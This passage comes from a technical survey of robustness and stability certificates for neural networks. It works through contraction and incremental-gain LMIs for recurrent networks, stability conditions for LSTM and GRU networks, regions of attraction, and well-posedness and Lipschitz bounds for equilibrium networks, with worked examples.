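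Lipschitz certificates have advantages over bound propagation when the task goes beyond certifying a single image. No straight line lies above ReLU on the whole real axis, so bound propagation cannot start when the input is unrestricted, and Kuang and colleagues note that it becomes uninformative even on large bounded domains. The slope restriction behind Lipschitz certificates, by contrast, holds everywhere. A global Lipschitz bound also needs to be computed only once. Each new image then takes a single division, whereas the verifier has to start again for every image and every radius. Other proofs can also use Lipschitz bounds. Wang and colleagues insert them into stability conditions for feedback loops that contain a network. Li and colleagues can verify stability conditions too, but only over a box fixed in advance.

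The camps are less distinct in practice. Hashemi and colleagues first find the interval for each neuron by enclosing the activation functions between straight lines and passing these lines through the layers, a technique they adapt from the original CROWN verifier. They then set up the LMI.

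## Stability and gain certificates for recurrent networks

The certificates in the previous section cover a fixed number of layers, but a recurrent network feeds each state into the next for as long as it runs. Methods from control theory handle this with a proof about a single time step that applies again at every later step.

### The contraction certificate

Run the recurrent network of the first section twice, with the same inputs but different starting states. The inputs cancel in the differences, which leaves

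$$\Delta x_{t+1} = A\,\Delta x_t + B_1\,\Delta w_t, \qquad \Delta v_t = C_1\,\Delta x_t .$$

The quantity $V_t = \Delta x_t^\top P\,\Delta x_t$ measures the gap between the two states, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. When $P = I$, $V_t$ is the squared ordinary length of $\Delta x_t$. Other choices of $P$ can give some directions more weight. The network is contracting if some $\alpha < 1$ satisfies $V_{t+1} \le \alpha^2 V_t$ at every step.

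As in the feedforward case, the claim fails for arbitrary $\Delta w$, and the S-procedure adds the diagonal constraint on the activation functions. It is enough that

$$\Delta x_{t+1}^\top P\,\Delta x_{t+1} - \alpha^2\,\Delta x_t^\top P\,\Delta x_t + 2\,\Delta w_t^\top T\,(C_1\Delta x_t - \Delta w_t) \le 0$$

for all $\Delta x_t$ and $\Delta w_t$. Substituting the update for $\Delta x_{t+1}$ turns this into the contraction LMI:

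$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - \alpha^2 P & A^\top P B_1 + C_1^\top T \\ B_1^\top P A + T C_1 & B_1^\top P B_1 - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

For a fixed $\alpha$, the matrix is linear in $P$ and $T$, so a solver can search for both at once, and bisection then finds the smallest $\alpha$ that works. Applying the inequality $t$ times gives $V_t \le \alpha^{2t}V_0$. Converting $V$ back to ordinary length introduces a constant factor $K$, the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $P$ to the smallest.

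For the single neuron $x_{t+1} = \tanh(a x_t + u_t)$, take $P = 1$ and $T = 1$. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha^2 & a \\ a & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has no positive eigenvalue exactly when $\alpha \ge |a|$. The LMI therefore certifies every weight between −1 and 1, and those are the only weights at which this neuron is contracting. With many neurons the test is no longer exact. Gokhale and colleagues note that a quadratic distance which works for every slope-restricted activation function has to satisfy $2^n$ matrix inequalities for $n$ neurons, one for each pattern of slopes 0 and 1. The LMI replaces them with a single inequality that a solver can check in polynomial time, but it rejects some networks that would pass all $2^n$.

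### Incremental gain for sequences of any length

Now let the inputs differ as well. The gap between the states may grow, but only as far as the input difference pays for it:

$$V_{t+1} - V_t \;\le\; \gamma^2\,|\Delta u_t|^2 - |\Delta y_t|^2 .$$

This is a dissipation inequality, with $V$ as the stored quantity and the right-hand side as the supply. Summing it from 0 to $T$ makes the intermediate values of $V$ cancel:

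$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}|\Delta y_t|^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2\sum_{t=0}^{T}|\Delta u_t|^2 + V_0 - V_{T+1} .$$

$V_{T+1}$ is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid bound. If the two runs start in the same state, $V_0 = 0$ and the incremental gain is at most $\gamma$. Otherwise, the bound has an added term $V_0$, which doesn't depend on the sequence length.

Stack $\Delta x_t$, $\Delta w_t$ and $\Delta u_t$ into one vector $z$. The next state difference is then $M_x z$ and the output difference is $M_y z$, with

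$$M_x = \begin{bmatrix} A & B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_y = \begin{bmatrix} C_2 & D_{21} & D_{22} \end{bmatrix} .$$

Adding the activation constraint gives the matrix condition

$$M_x^\top P M_x + M_y^\top M_y + \begin{bmatrix} -P & C_1^\top T & 0 \\ TC_1 & -2T & TD_{12} \\ 0 & D_{12}^\top T & -\gamma^2 I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The matrix in the inequality has one row for each state, neuron and input, so a network with 10 states, 100 neurons and 5 inputs gives a 115 × 115 matrix. The resulting bound holds for any number of time steps. If the inequality is strict, the same $P$ also proves contraction, because the stored quantity shrinks at every step when $\Delta u = 0$.

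The tanh neuron with weight 0.5 has a certificate that fits on one line. Write $x$ for its previous output and $w$ for its present one, and choose $P = 1$, $T = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$:

$$(\Delta w^2 - \Delta x^2) + \Delta w^2 - 4\Delta u^2 + 4\Delta w(0.5\Delta x + \Delta u - \Delta w) = -(\Delta x - \Delta w)^2 - (2\Delta u - \Delta w)^2 \le 0 .$$

The bound of 2 equals the exact incremental gain derived by hand in the second section. For other weights with $|a| < 1$, the best choice of $P$ and $T$ also gives the exact value, $1/(1-|a|)$.

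Vahedi Noori and colleagues use the same summation for the ordinary gain, with constraints that link time steps. Their stored quantity also depends on the past values in the window, so the matrix grows with the window length but still not with the sequence length.

A gain describes the response to the worst input, which for a slow system is a disturbance that keeps pushing in one direction. Pauli, Berberich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Robustness analysis and training of recurrent neural networks using dissipativity theory*, pair the gain with the $H_2$ performance, which for a linear system is the size of the response to random noise. For example, the linear system $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ with output $x_t$ has a gain of 10, since a constant input of 1 drives the state to 10. Independent noise of standard deviation 1 produces an output with a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{1-0.81} \approx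 2.3$. The $H_2$ performance is the more realistic measure when the disturbance is sensor noise and not chosen by an adversary. The paper derives matrix inequalities for both measures and uses them as constraints during training.

### Two neurons with a weight norm of 2

The quickest test for contraction is to check that the norm of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1. It is the contraction LMI with $P$ and $T$ both fixed at $I$, and it rejects many harmless networks. Take

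$$x_{t+1} = \sigma(Wx_t + u_t), \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The norm of $W$ is 2, so the test fails, but changing the norm helps, as it did for the linear system in the second section. We weight the squared distance by $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 16)$, so that a gap in the second neuron counts four times as much as a gap in the first. After one step, the first gap is at most $2|\Delta x^2|$ and the second is zero, so the weighted distance is at most $2|\Delta x^2|$. Before the step it was at least $4|\Delta x^2|$, so it shrinks by at least half at every step. With this $P$, the matrix $T = \mathrm{diag}(1,16)$ satisfies the LMI for $\alpha = 0.5$.

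Written out neuron by neuron, the network is

$$x^1_{t+1} = \sigma(2x^2_t + u^1_t), \qquad x^2_{t+1} = \sigma(u^2_t) .$$

The second neuron feeds the first and nothing feeds back, so the network is a feedforward chain with a one-step delay between its two layers. After two steps, its state no longer depends on where it started. With $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, c^2)$, the contraction factor is $\alpha = 2/c$, which we can make as small as we like by increasing $c$, the weight on the second neuron. But the constant $K$ rises to $c$, so the bound on the ordinary distance after one step stays at $K\alpha = 2$.

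A fast contraction rate doesn't guarantee a small gain either. If the output consists of both neurons' new values, the incremental gain of this network with ReLU or tanh is $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, the norm of the matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$. The contraction rate limits how long a disturbance lasts, but the gain also depends on how large the disturbance grows before it decays.

### Stability proofs before contraction

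Many of these methods date from the 1990s, when the usual goal was to prove that a single resting state was stable, rather than to prove contraction. In *NLq theory*, Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997) wrote many recurrent architectures as a single class of systems in which $q$ linear and $q$ nonlinear layers alternate within each time step, and gave sufficient conditions for global asymptotic stability and input–output stability. One type of condition uses diagonal scaling, which for a single layer means finding a diagonal matrix $D$ for which the norm of $DWD^{-1}$ is below 1. In the two-neuron example, $D = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ reduces the norm from 2 to 0.5.

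Chu and Glover (1999), in *Bounds of the induced norm and model reduction errors*, used the fact that all neurons share one activation function. Their conditions prove stability and bound the ordinary gain with a diagonally dominant $P$, in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For such a $P$, $x^\top P x$ is a sum of squares of single states $x_i$ and of pairs $x_i \pm x_j$, with non-negative weights. An odd activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, such as tanh, can't increase any of these squares, so it is enough to check the linear part.

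An example shows what this adds. Let

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(Wx_t), \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Both neurons respond to the sum $s = x^1 + x^2$ with opposite signs, so the sum is zero after one step and the state is zero after two. Diagonal scaling can't bring the norm of $W$ below 4. But the diagonally dominant function

$$V(x) = 0.1\big((x^1)^2 + (x^2)^2\big) + 0.9\,(x^1 + x^2)^2$$

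is at least $0.95s^2$ before a step and at most $0.8s^2$ after it, so it falls by at least 15% per step.

This proves stability but not contraction. Under the constant input $(-2, 10)$, the second neuron saturates near 1 and the first follows almost exactly $x^1_{t+1} = \tanh(2x^1_t)$, which has two stable states near ±0.96, so the network is not contracting. With one constraint per neuron, any proof of stability would also prove contraction, because comparing a trajectory with the resting state leads to the same LMI as comparing two trajectories. The pairwise terms can only be used to prove stability, because they hold for the values of one trajectory but fail for differences between two, as the section on quadratic constraints showed.

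Trained networks also have offsets, which move the resting state away from zero. Barabanov and Prokhorov (2002), in *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, adapted absolute-stability theory to networks with fixed weights, no external input and nonzero offsets. Measured from the resting value $v^*$, each activation function becomes $\sigma(v^* + v) - \sigma(v^*)$, which still passes through zero. However, the slope of a line from the origin to any other point on its graph may stay well below 1. For the neuron $h_t = \tanh(1.2h_{t-1} + 1)$ from the second section, this slope never exceeds 0.553. Since $1.2 \times 0.553$ is below 2/3, each step shrinks the distance to the resting state by at least a third, as stated there.

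A year later, Barabanov and Prokhorov (2003), in *A new method for stability analysis of nonlinear discrete-time systems*, went beyond quadratic functions. Their method starts with a region that every trajectory enters and shrinks it step by step, which in effect tests whether the system has any convex Lyapunov function (a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory). For the same neuron, the region starts as the interval from −1 to 1, which contains all outputs. It shrinks to −0.20 to 0.98 after one step, 0.64 to 0.97 after two, and 0.94 to 0.97 after three.

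With many neurons the region is a polytope, and each step involves maximising nonconvex functions over it. *Optimization Problems Arising in Stability Analysis of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the standard absolute-stability criteria as rather weak by comparison, and derives conditions under which such a function has at most one local maximum on any hyperplane. These conditions make the maximisation more manageable, but it still takes much more computation than solving one LMI.

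Kim, Patron and Braatz (2018) put the common types of dynamic network into one standard form, essentially the Lur'e form. They then derived LMI stability conditions that can use extra properties of the activation function, such as local slope limits or odd symmetry. Like the other results in this line of work, these conditions concern stability. A Lipschitz bound on sequences requires constraints that still hold after taking differences.

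### LSTM and GRU networks

The two most widely used recurrent architectures, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), do not fit the Lur'e form directly. Their gates are sigmoid neurons whose outputs multiply other signals, and a product of two signals is not a slope-restricted function of one variable. In *Reconciling Deep Learning and Control Theory*, Bonassi (2023) derives sufficient conditions for input-to-state stability (ISS) and incremental ISS of both shallow and deep LSTMs and GRUs.

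For a GRU, the argument behind a condition of this kind takes a few lines. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = z\odot x_t + (1-z)\odot r, \qquad r = \tanh\big(W_ru_t + U_r(f\odot x_t) + b_r\big),$$

where the gates $z$ and $f$ are sigmoids of $W_zu_t + U_zx_t + b_z$ and $W_fu_t + U_fx_t + b_f$. If the state starts between −1 and 1 it stays there, as each new entry is an average of the old one and a tanh. If the inputs are bounded, the gates stay below some limits $\bar z$ and $\bar f$ that are less than 1.

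Compare two runs with the same input, and measure the gap by its largest entry. A sigmoid has slope at most 1/4, so the product $f\odot x$ differs by at most $\bar f + \tfrac14\|U_f\|$ times the gap, where $\|U\|$ is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Hence $r$ differs by at most $\kappa$ times the gap, with $\kappa = \|U_r\|\,(\bar f + \tfrac14\|U_f\|)$. The gates $z$ differ too, by at most $\tfrac14\|U_z\|$ times the gap, and this difference multiplies $x - r$, whose entries are at most 2 in size. When $\kappa < 1$, the gap therefore shrinks at every step if

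$$\tfrac12\,\|U_z\| \;<\; (1-\bar z)(1-\kappa) .$$

An LSTM has two state vectors, so the same reasoning gives a 2 × 2 matrix of bounds, and the condition is that the powers of this matrix tend to zero.

Checking such a condition takes a few row sums rather than a semidefinite program, even for a network with thousands of neurons. Bonassi adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. The penalty does not guarantee that the trained network satisfies the condition, but checking this after training takes only the same few sums. Bonassi then uses incremental ISS of the trained model to prove closed-loop stability for predictive controllers built on it.

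The test is conservative because every estimate assumes the worst gate values and the worst signs at the same time. If a gate can reach $\bar z = 0.9$, which means keeping 90% of the old state, then $\|U_z\|$ has to be below 0.2, so the gate can depend only weakly on the state. A GRU that relies on its gates for long memory will usually fail the test even if it is stable. The row sums also ignore any scaling between neurons. The same kind of norm gives 2 for the two-neuron chain above.

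### Other norms and continuous time

Weights can repair the row-sum test. Divide the gap at neuron $i$ by a positive number $c_i$ before taking the largest entry. The network $x_{t+1} = \sigma(Wx_t + u_t)$ is then contracting with factor $\alpha$ if

$$\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,c_j \le \alpha\,c_i \qquad\text{for every neuron } i .$$

These inequalities are linear in the $c_i$ and have a solution for some $\alpha < 1$ exactly when all eigenvalues of the matrix of absolute weights lie inside the unit circle. The two-neuron chain passes this test because both eigenvalues of its matrix are zero. The test requires an eigenvalue computation instead of a semidefinite program. The resulting certificate bounds each neuron's deviation separately, which suits disturbances with a separate bound for each sensor.

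What gets lost is cancellation between positive and negative weights. The matrix

$$W = 0.6\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has Euclidean norm 0.85, so the network is contracting, but its absolute values have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the weighted row sums fail. In discrete time this can only happen in one direction. Whenever the absolute-value test succeeds, a diagonal $P$ for the contraction LMI exists as well.

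Bullo and co-workers developed this approach for networks in continuous time in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021). The model is $\dot x = -x + \sigma(Wx + u)$, where the term $-x$ is a leak that pulls each neuron back to rest. Follow the neuron with the largest weighted gap. The leak reduces that gap, a negative weight from the neuron to itself reduces it further, and the other neurons can add at most their absolute weights. Contraction therefore follows from

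$$W_{ii}\,c_i + \sum_{j\ne i}|W_{ij}|\,c_j < c_i \qquad\text{for every } i .$$

The stability condition can take the sign of the self-weight into account in continuous time but not in discrete time, where a large negative self-weight can cause oscillation. For example, the neuron $\dot x = -x + \tanh(-5x + u)$ is contracting at rate 1, but its discrete counterpart $x_{t+1} = \tanh(-5x_t)$ overshoots and ends up alternating between two values near ±1.

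*RNNs of RNNs* (2021) gives a related test for the Euclidean case. If all weights are non-negative and the linear system $\dot x = -x + Wx$ is stable, the nonlinear network is contracting in a diagonally weighted distance. For weights of mixed sign, the test uses absolute values, so it suits networks with small or sparse weights but fails for networks whose stability depends on strongly negative self-weights.

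The sharpest Euclidean conditions so far come from Gokhale and colleagues (2026). They cover firing-rate networks, in which the activation function acts on the weighted sum as above, and Hopfield networks, $\dot x = -x + W\sigma(x) + u$, in which it acts on each state before the weights do. A matrix $W$ satisfies the conditions for one kind of network exactly when its transpose satisfies them for the other. Every $W$ that satisfies the discrete-time condition also satisfies the continuous-time one. Restricting the activation function's slopes to between 0 and 1, instead of between −1 and 1, never shrinks the set of matrices that satisfy the conditions. For symmetric weights, the continuous-time condition is exact. If the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $W$ lies between 0 and 1, the network is contracting at rate $1-\lambda$, and no better rate is possible because the linear network with the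 same weights contracts at exactly this rate.

Without symmetry, stability at every fixed slope pattern is not enough. Gokhale and colleagues use a known counterexample with

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

When the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, a quadratic distance shrinks only if it weights the second state more than four times as heavily as the first. When the neurons' roles are reversed, the weighting must be reversed too, so no fixed $P$ satisfies both conditions.

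Nor is the trouble confined to the proof. Take ReLU activations and an input that keeps only the first neuron active for one unit of time and only the second for the next. Over these two units the difference between two nearby trajectories multiplies by

$$e^{-2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ -4 & -15 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has an eigenvalue of about −1.9. A small gap in the matching direction nearly doubles in every cycle until it is large enough to change which neurons are active.

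### Contraction and long-term memory

A contracting network cannot store a bit indefinitely, as the neuron with weight 1.2 in the second section does, which is a serious drawback for tasks that require memory. Even one neuron that can store a bit on its own prevents the LMI from giving a larger network a global certificate, whatever the other neurons do. The LMI requires a matrix with no positive eigenvalues, so none of that matrix's diagonal blocks can have a positive eigenvalue either. For $x_{t+1} = \sigma(Wx_t + u_t)$, applying this to the block formed by the two rows and columns that belong to neuron $i$ gives $|W_{ii}| \le \alpha$.

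This is a minor drawback in the uses that Manchester and colleagues have in mind, where a model should forget its unknown starting state. Contraction also permits slow forgetting. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the bound on an old disturbance's effect takes 69 steps to halve. But the tanh neuron with weight 0.99 has an incremental gain of 100, so its longer memory comes with greater sensitivity to lasting disturbances.

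When a network has to store something permanently, the certificate can cover a region of states instead of all of them. Take the latch again, $h_t = \tanh(1.2h_{t-1} + u_t)$, and suppose the disturbances satisfy $|u_t| \le 0.05$. If $h_{t-1}$ is at least 0.5, the argument of tanh is at least 0.55, so $h_t$ is again at least 0.5. The state can never leave the interval from 0.5 to 1. The slope of tanh there is at most 0.75, so the gap between two trajectories in the interval obeys

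$$|\Delta h_t| \le 0.75\,\big(1.2\,|\Delta h_{t-1}| + |\Delta u_t|\big) .$$

The neuron is contracting in this region with factor 0.9, and its incremental gain is at most $0.75/(1-0.9) = 7.5$. By symmetry the same holds between −1 and −0.5. An input pulse of 2 moves the state from the lower interval to the upper one in a single step, and a pulse of −2 moves it back. The network keeps its bit forever under small disturbances and has a Lipschitz bound within each interval. It has no such bound across the two intervals, and it shouldn't have one, because the stored bit is supposed to affect the network's later behavior.

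With many neurons, the region is usually an ellipsoid. In an early example, *Robust local stability of multilayer recurrent neural networks*, Suykens, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000) treat a network with two hidden layers as a linear system with a nonlinear perturbation. They use a level set of a quadratic function to describe part of the basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the resting state.

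*Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) makes the ellipsoid an unknown in the LMI. One matrix inequality ensures that the quadratic function decreases at every step. It uses a constraint on the activation functions that holds only in a limited region, so a further inequality per neuron keeps the ellipsoid inside that region. The local constraint adds an unknown matrix, which gives the solver more freedom than the global condition does. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it and converges to the resting state.

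Ellipsoids can fit the true basin badly. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, call existing estimates generally conservative and build models whose basin is known exactly. A neural ODE is a differential equation $\dot x = f(x)$ with a neural network as its right-hand side. They train a second function $V$ along with $f$ and correct $f$ so that

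$$\nabla V(x)^\top f(x) = -\big(1 - V(x)^2\big)\,\phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ is positive except at the resting state. Inside the set $V < 1$ the function $V$ falls towards zero, and at $V = 1$ its rate of change vanishes, so no trajectory crosses the boundary. The equation $\dot x = -x + x^3$ is a simple case: $V = x^2$ satisfies the condition with $\phi = 2x^2/(1+x^2)$, and the basin is exactly the interval from −1 to 1. Harting and colleagues prove that their models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable resting state on its basin. The models have no external input, so the guarantee concerns the starting state and not disturbances along the way.

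A network with several memories needs several resting states. Harting and colleagues point to earlier designs that use a function $V$ with several minima. Every trajectory then converges to one of the minima, but the certificate does not specify which starting states lead to which minimum. This matters for a memory because the size of each basin determines how large an error the network can correct before it recalls the wrong item. For the latch without input, the basins are known exactly, with all positive states going to one value and all negative states to the other. For larger networks, the regional LMIs can certify an ellipsoid around each stored state separately, which requires solving one semidefinite program per memory.

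## Equilibrium networks: static maps with an internal loop

The first section drew a feedforward network as a loop between its weights and its activation functions. The zeros on and above the diagonal of $D_{11}$ kept that loop from being circular. An equilibrium network drops this restriction. With $D$, $B$ and $C$ as short names for $D_{11}$, $D_{12}$ and $D_{21}$, it has the form

$$w = \sigma(Dw + Bu + b), \qquad y = Cw + c,$$

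where $D$ may be any square matrix. The hidden values $w$ stand on both sides, so computing them means solving an equation. The output still depends on the present input alone, which makes the network static, but its weights can form the same feedback loops as those of a recurrent network.

### From layers to a loop

*Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) showed that most standard architectures fit this form. For a feedforward network, $D$ is the matrix from the first section, whose only nonzero blocks are the weights directly below the diagonal. Solving the equation from the top down is then the ordinary forward pass. Residual networks, in which some signals skip a layer, only add blocks further below the diagonal.

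Two neurons show what changes when an entry above the diagonal appears. The feedforward chain $w_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, $w_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3w_1 - 1)$ gives $w = (1, 2)$ at $u = 1$. Now let the second neuron inhibit the first:

$$w_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 2w_2), \qquad w_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3w_1 - 1), \qquad D = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At $u = 1$ both equations have to hold at once, and the solution is $w = (3/7,\ 2/7)$.

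*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) describes such a model as an infinitely deep network whose layers all share the same weights. Its practical advantage is that training needs less memory, because it can differentiate the equation at its solution instead of storing the values of every layer. The drawback is that the equation may have several solutions or none. A network is well-posed if its equation has exactly one solution for every input.

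### One neuron

Take $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(dw + u)$. If $d < 1$, the only solution is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u)}{1-d} .$$

If $d = 2$, the input $u = -1$ has two solutions, $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, and the input $u = 1$ has none. If $d = 1$, no positive input has a solution. The network is therefore well-posed exactly when $d < 1$, with no lower bound on $d$.

A unique solution does not guarantee that repeatedly applying the right-hand side will converge to it. With $d = -5$ and $u = 1$, the solution is $1/6$, but starting from 0, the iteration gives 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(-4) = 0$, then 1 again, and alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

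### A condition for exactly one solution

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, proved that a network is well-posed if some diagonal matrix $T$ with positive entries satisfies

$$2T - TD - D^\top T \succ 0 ,$$

where $\succ 0$ means that all eigenvalues are positive. Uniqueness takes two lines. Suppose the same input had two solutions that differ by $\Delta w$. The inputs of the activation functions then differ by $\Delta v = D\Delta w$, and the diagonal quadratic constraint requires

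$$0 \le 2\,\Delta w^\top T(D\Delta w - \Delta w) = -\Delta w^\top(2T - TD - D^\top T)\,\Delta w .$$

The right-hand side is negative unless $\Delta w = 0$, so the two solutions coincide.

Existence needs another argument, and for ReLU a damped update supplies it. With a small step $\alpha > 0$, repeat

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w + \alpha\,(Dw + Bu + b - w)\big) .$$

A point that this update leaves unchanged solves the original equation, and vice versa. Measure the gap between two starting points by $\Delta w^\top T\Delta w$. Before the ReLU acts, one step changes the squared gap by

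$$-\alpha\,\Delta w^\top(2T - TD - D^\top T)\Delta w + \alpha^2\,\Delta w^\top(I-D)^\top T(I-D)\Delta w .$$

For small $\alpha$ the first term dominates, so the gap shrinks by a fixed factor, and the ReLU doesn't enlarge it. The update therefore always converges to a single point. Winston and Kolter's theory of monotone operators extends the argument to other activation functions, and Revay and colleagues proved that the argument holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1.

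In the two-neuron loop, $T = \mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ cancels the cross terms and leaves $2T$, which has positive eigenvalues. Every feedforward network has a suitable $T$, because the multipliers of earlier layers can be made as large as necessary. In the chain with weight 3, for example, the first multiplier must be more than 2.25 times the second.

The condition is exact for one neuron, where it reduces to $2T(1-d) > 0$. With more neurons, it can fail for well-posed networks. One example is a ring of three neurons in which each inhibits the next with weight $-3$. Raising $w_1$ lowers $w_2$, which raises $w_3$, which lowers the value that returns to $w_1$. The equation for $w_1$ therefore sets a rising line equal to a curve that never rises, so it has exactly one solution. The matrix inequality still fails for this ring, and for any ring of three with inhibiting weights of size 2 or more.

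ReLU networks have an exact test for well-posedness. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) rewrites them as linear complementarity problems, in which each neuron has two non-negative quantities, at least one of which must be zero. The network is well-posed if and only if every principal minor of $I - D$ is positive. A principal minor is the determinant of a submatrix that keeps the same set of rows and columns. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n - 1$ of them, so the matrix inequality remains useful.

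### The Lipschitz condition

To bound the Lipschitz constant, let the inputs differ as well. Then $\Delta v = D\Delta w + B\Delta u$ and $\Delta y = C\Delta w$, and the S-procedure asks for

$$\|C\Delta w\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta u\|^2 + 2\,\Delta w^\top T(D\Delta w + B\Delta u - \Delta w) \le 0$$

for all $\Delta u$ and $\Delta w$. Written as a matrix inequality, this is the general LipSDP condition for feedforward networks, with one multiplier per neuron, and $\sqrt\rho$ is again the Lipschitz bound. The derivation never uses the zeros in $D$, so it also holds when $D$ contains loops.

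The loop does add one requirement. A bound on the distance between solutions is worth little if there are no solutions. Revay and colleagues therefore use the strict version, which, with $\rho = \gamma^2$ and $T = \gamma\Lambda$, is equivalent to

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top\Lambda - \frac1\gamma\,C^\top C - \frac1\gamma\,\Lambda BB^\top\Lambda \succ 0 .$$

The last two terms can only reduce the eigenvalues, so any network that satisfies this condition is also well-posed. Conversely, a network that satisfies the well-posedness condition satisfies this one for a large enough $\gamma$, so it has a finite Lipschitz bound.

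For the neuron with $d = -5$ and output $y = w$, choose $T = 1/6$ and $\rho = 1/36$. The left-hand side of the S-procedure inequality collapses to

$$\Delta w^2 - \tfrac{1}{36}\Delta u^2 + \tfrac13\,\Delta w(\Delta u - 6\Delta w) = -\big(\Delta w - \tfrac16\Delta u\big)^2 \le 0 ,$$

which proves a bound of $1/6$. That is the slope of the exact solution $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)/6$. The strong negative feedback that ruins the plain update makes the static network very insensitive.

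### The same weights in a recurrent network

The recurrent network $w_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-5w_t + u_t)$ has the same weights but no such guarantee. With constant input 1, it stays at $1/6$ if it starts there. If the first input is 1.01 instead, the next states are about 0.177, 0.117 and 0.417, and then the state alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A single input disturbance of 0.01 permanently changes the output, so the incremental gain is infinite.

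In continuous time the neuron is contracting at rate 1, like the tanh neuron with the same weight in the previous section:

$$\dot w = -w + \mathrm{ReLU}(-5w + u) .$$

The right-hand side has slope −1 where the ReLU is off and −6 where it is on. In continuous time, the feedback slows the state before it overshoots, whereas in the discrete update the state makes its whole jump before the feedback responds. Simulating the differential equation with time step $h$ multiplies a gap by a factor between $1 - 6h$ and $1 - h$ at each step. The gap therefore shrinks for every $h$ below $1/3$, but the plain update is the case $h = 1$.

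With several neurons, the well-posedness condition still guarantees that the continuous-time network settles at every constant input. Write the network as $\dot v = -v + D\sigma(v) + Bu + b$, let $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ be the distances from the solution $(v^*, w^*)$, and take

$$V = \sum_i \lambda_i\int_{v_i^*}^{v_i}\big(\sigma(s) - \sigma(v_i^*)\big)\,ds \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Since $\Delta w_i\Delta v_i \ge \Delta w_i^2$, this function satisfies

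$$\dot V = \Delta w^\top T(D\Delta w - \Delta v) \le -\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top(2T - TD - D^\top T)\Delta w .$$

Hence $\Delta w$ decays to zero, and the leak term makes $\Delta v$ decay to zero too. The state converges to the static network's hidden values from any starting point.

The static condition does not guarantee contraction under changing inputs, which is a stronger requirement. Revay and colleagues state that the differential equation is contracting whenever the condition holds, but the two-neuron network with weights 4 and −4 from the previous section is a counterexample. With $T = I$, the cross terms cancel and the condition becomes $2I \succ 0$, so the static network is well-posed. In its continuous-time counterpart, however, a changing input can make small gaps between trajectories grow. Their proof keeps only the real part of a frequency response, and the omitted part vanishes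 only if $TD$ is symmetric. The same paper's proof of existence by convex optimisation also needs a symmetric $TD$, which excludes every feedforward network with more than one hidden layer, unless its layers are unconnected. The well-posedness theorem is still correct because the damped update doesn't rely on symmetry.

### Monotone, absolute-value and infinity-norm conditions

Winston and Kolter's monotone condition came a few months earlier and is the special case $T = I$, which requires the eigenvalues of $2I - D - D^\top$ to be positive. Without adjustable multipliers, it fails even for a two-neuron feedforward chain whose connecting weight is 2 or more. For ReLU networks, fixing $T = I$ excludes no functions, because rescaling each neuron turns any suitable $T$ into the identity and leaves the network's function unchanged. For tanh networks, adjustable multipliers allow functions that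 the monotone condition excludes.

El Ghaoui and colleagues required all eigenvalues of the matrix of absolute weights to lie inside the unit circle. This is the weighted row-sum test of the previous section, and it guarantees that the plain update converges. It certifies both the static network and the discrete-time recurrent network, but for one neuron it allows only $|d| < 1$.

*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) relaxed this condition by letting negative self-weights help satisfy it. The relaxed condition is the inequality that proved contraction for continuous-time networks in the previous section, with $D$ in place of $W$, so it certifies both a static network and its continuous-time recurrent counterpart, with inputs that may change over time. It also implies that a suitable $T$ exists for the matrix inequality of Revay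 and colleagues. The table shows which conditions each of four example networks satisfies. All four are well-posed with ReLU.

| Weights | Absolute values | Infinity norm | Monotone ($T = I$) | Diagonal $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, $d = -5$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Feedforward chain, weight 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Two neurons, weights 4 and −4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ring of three, weights −3 | no | no | no | no |

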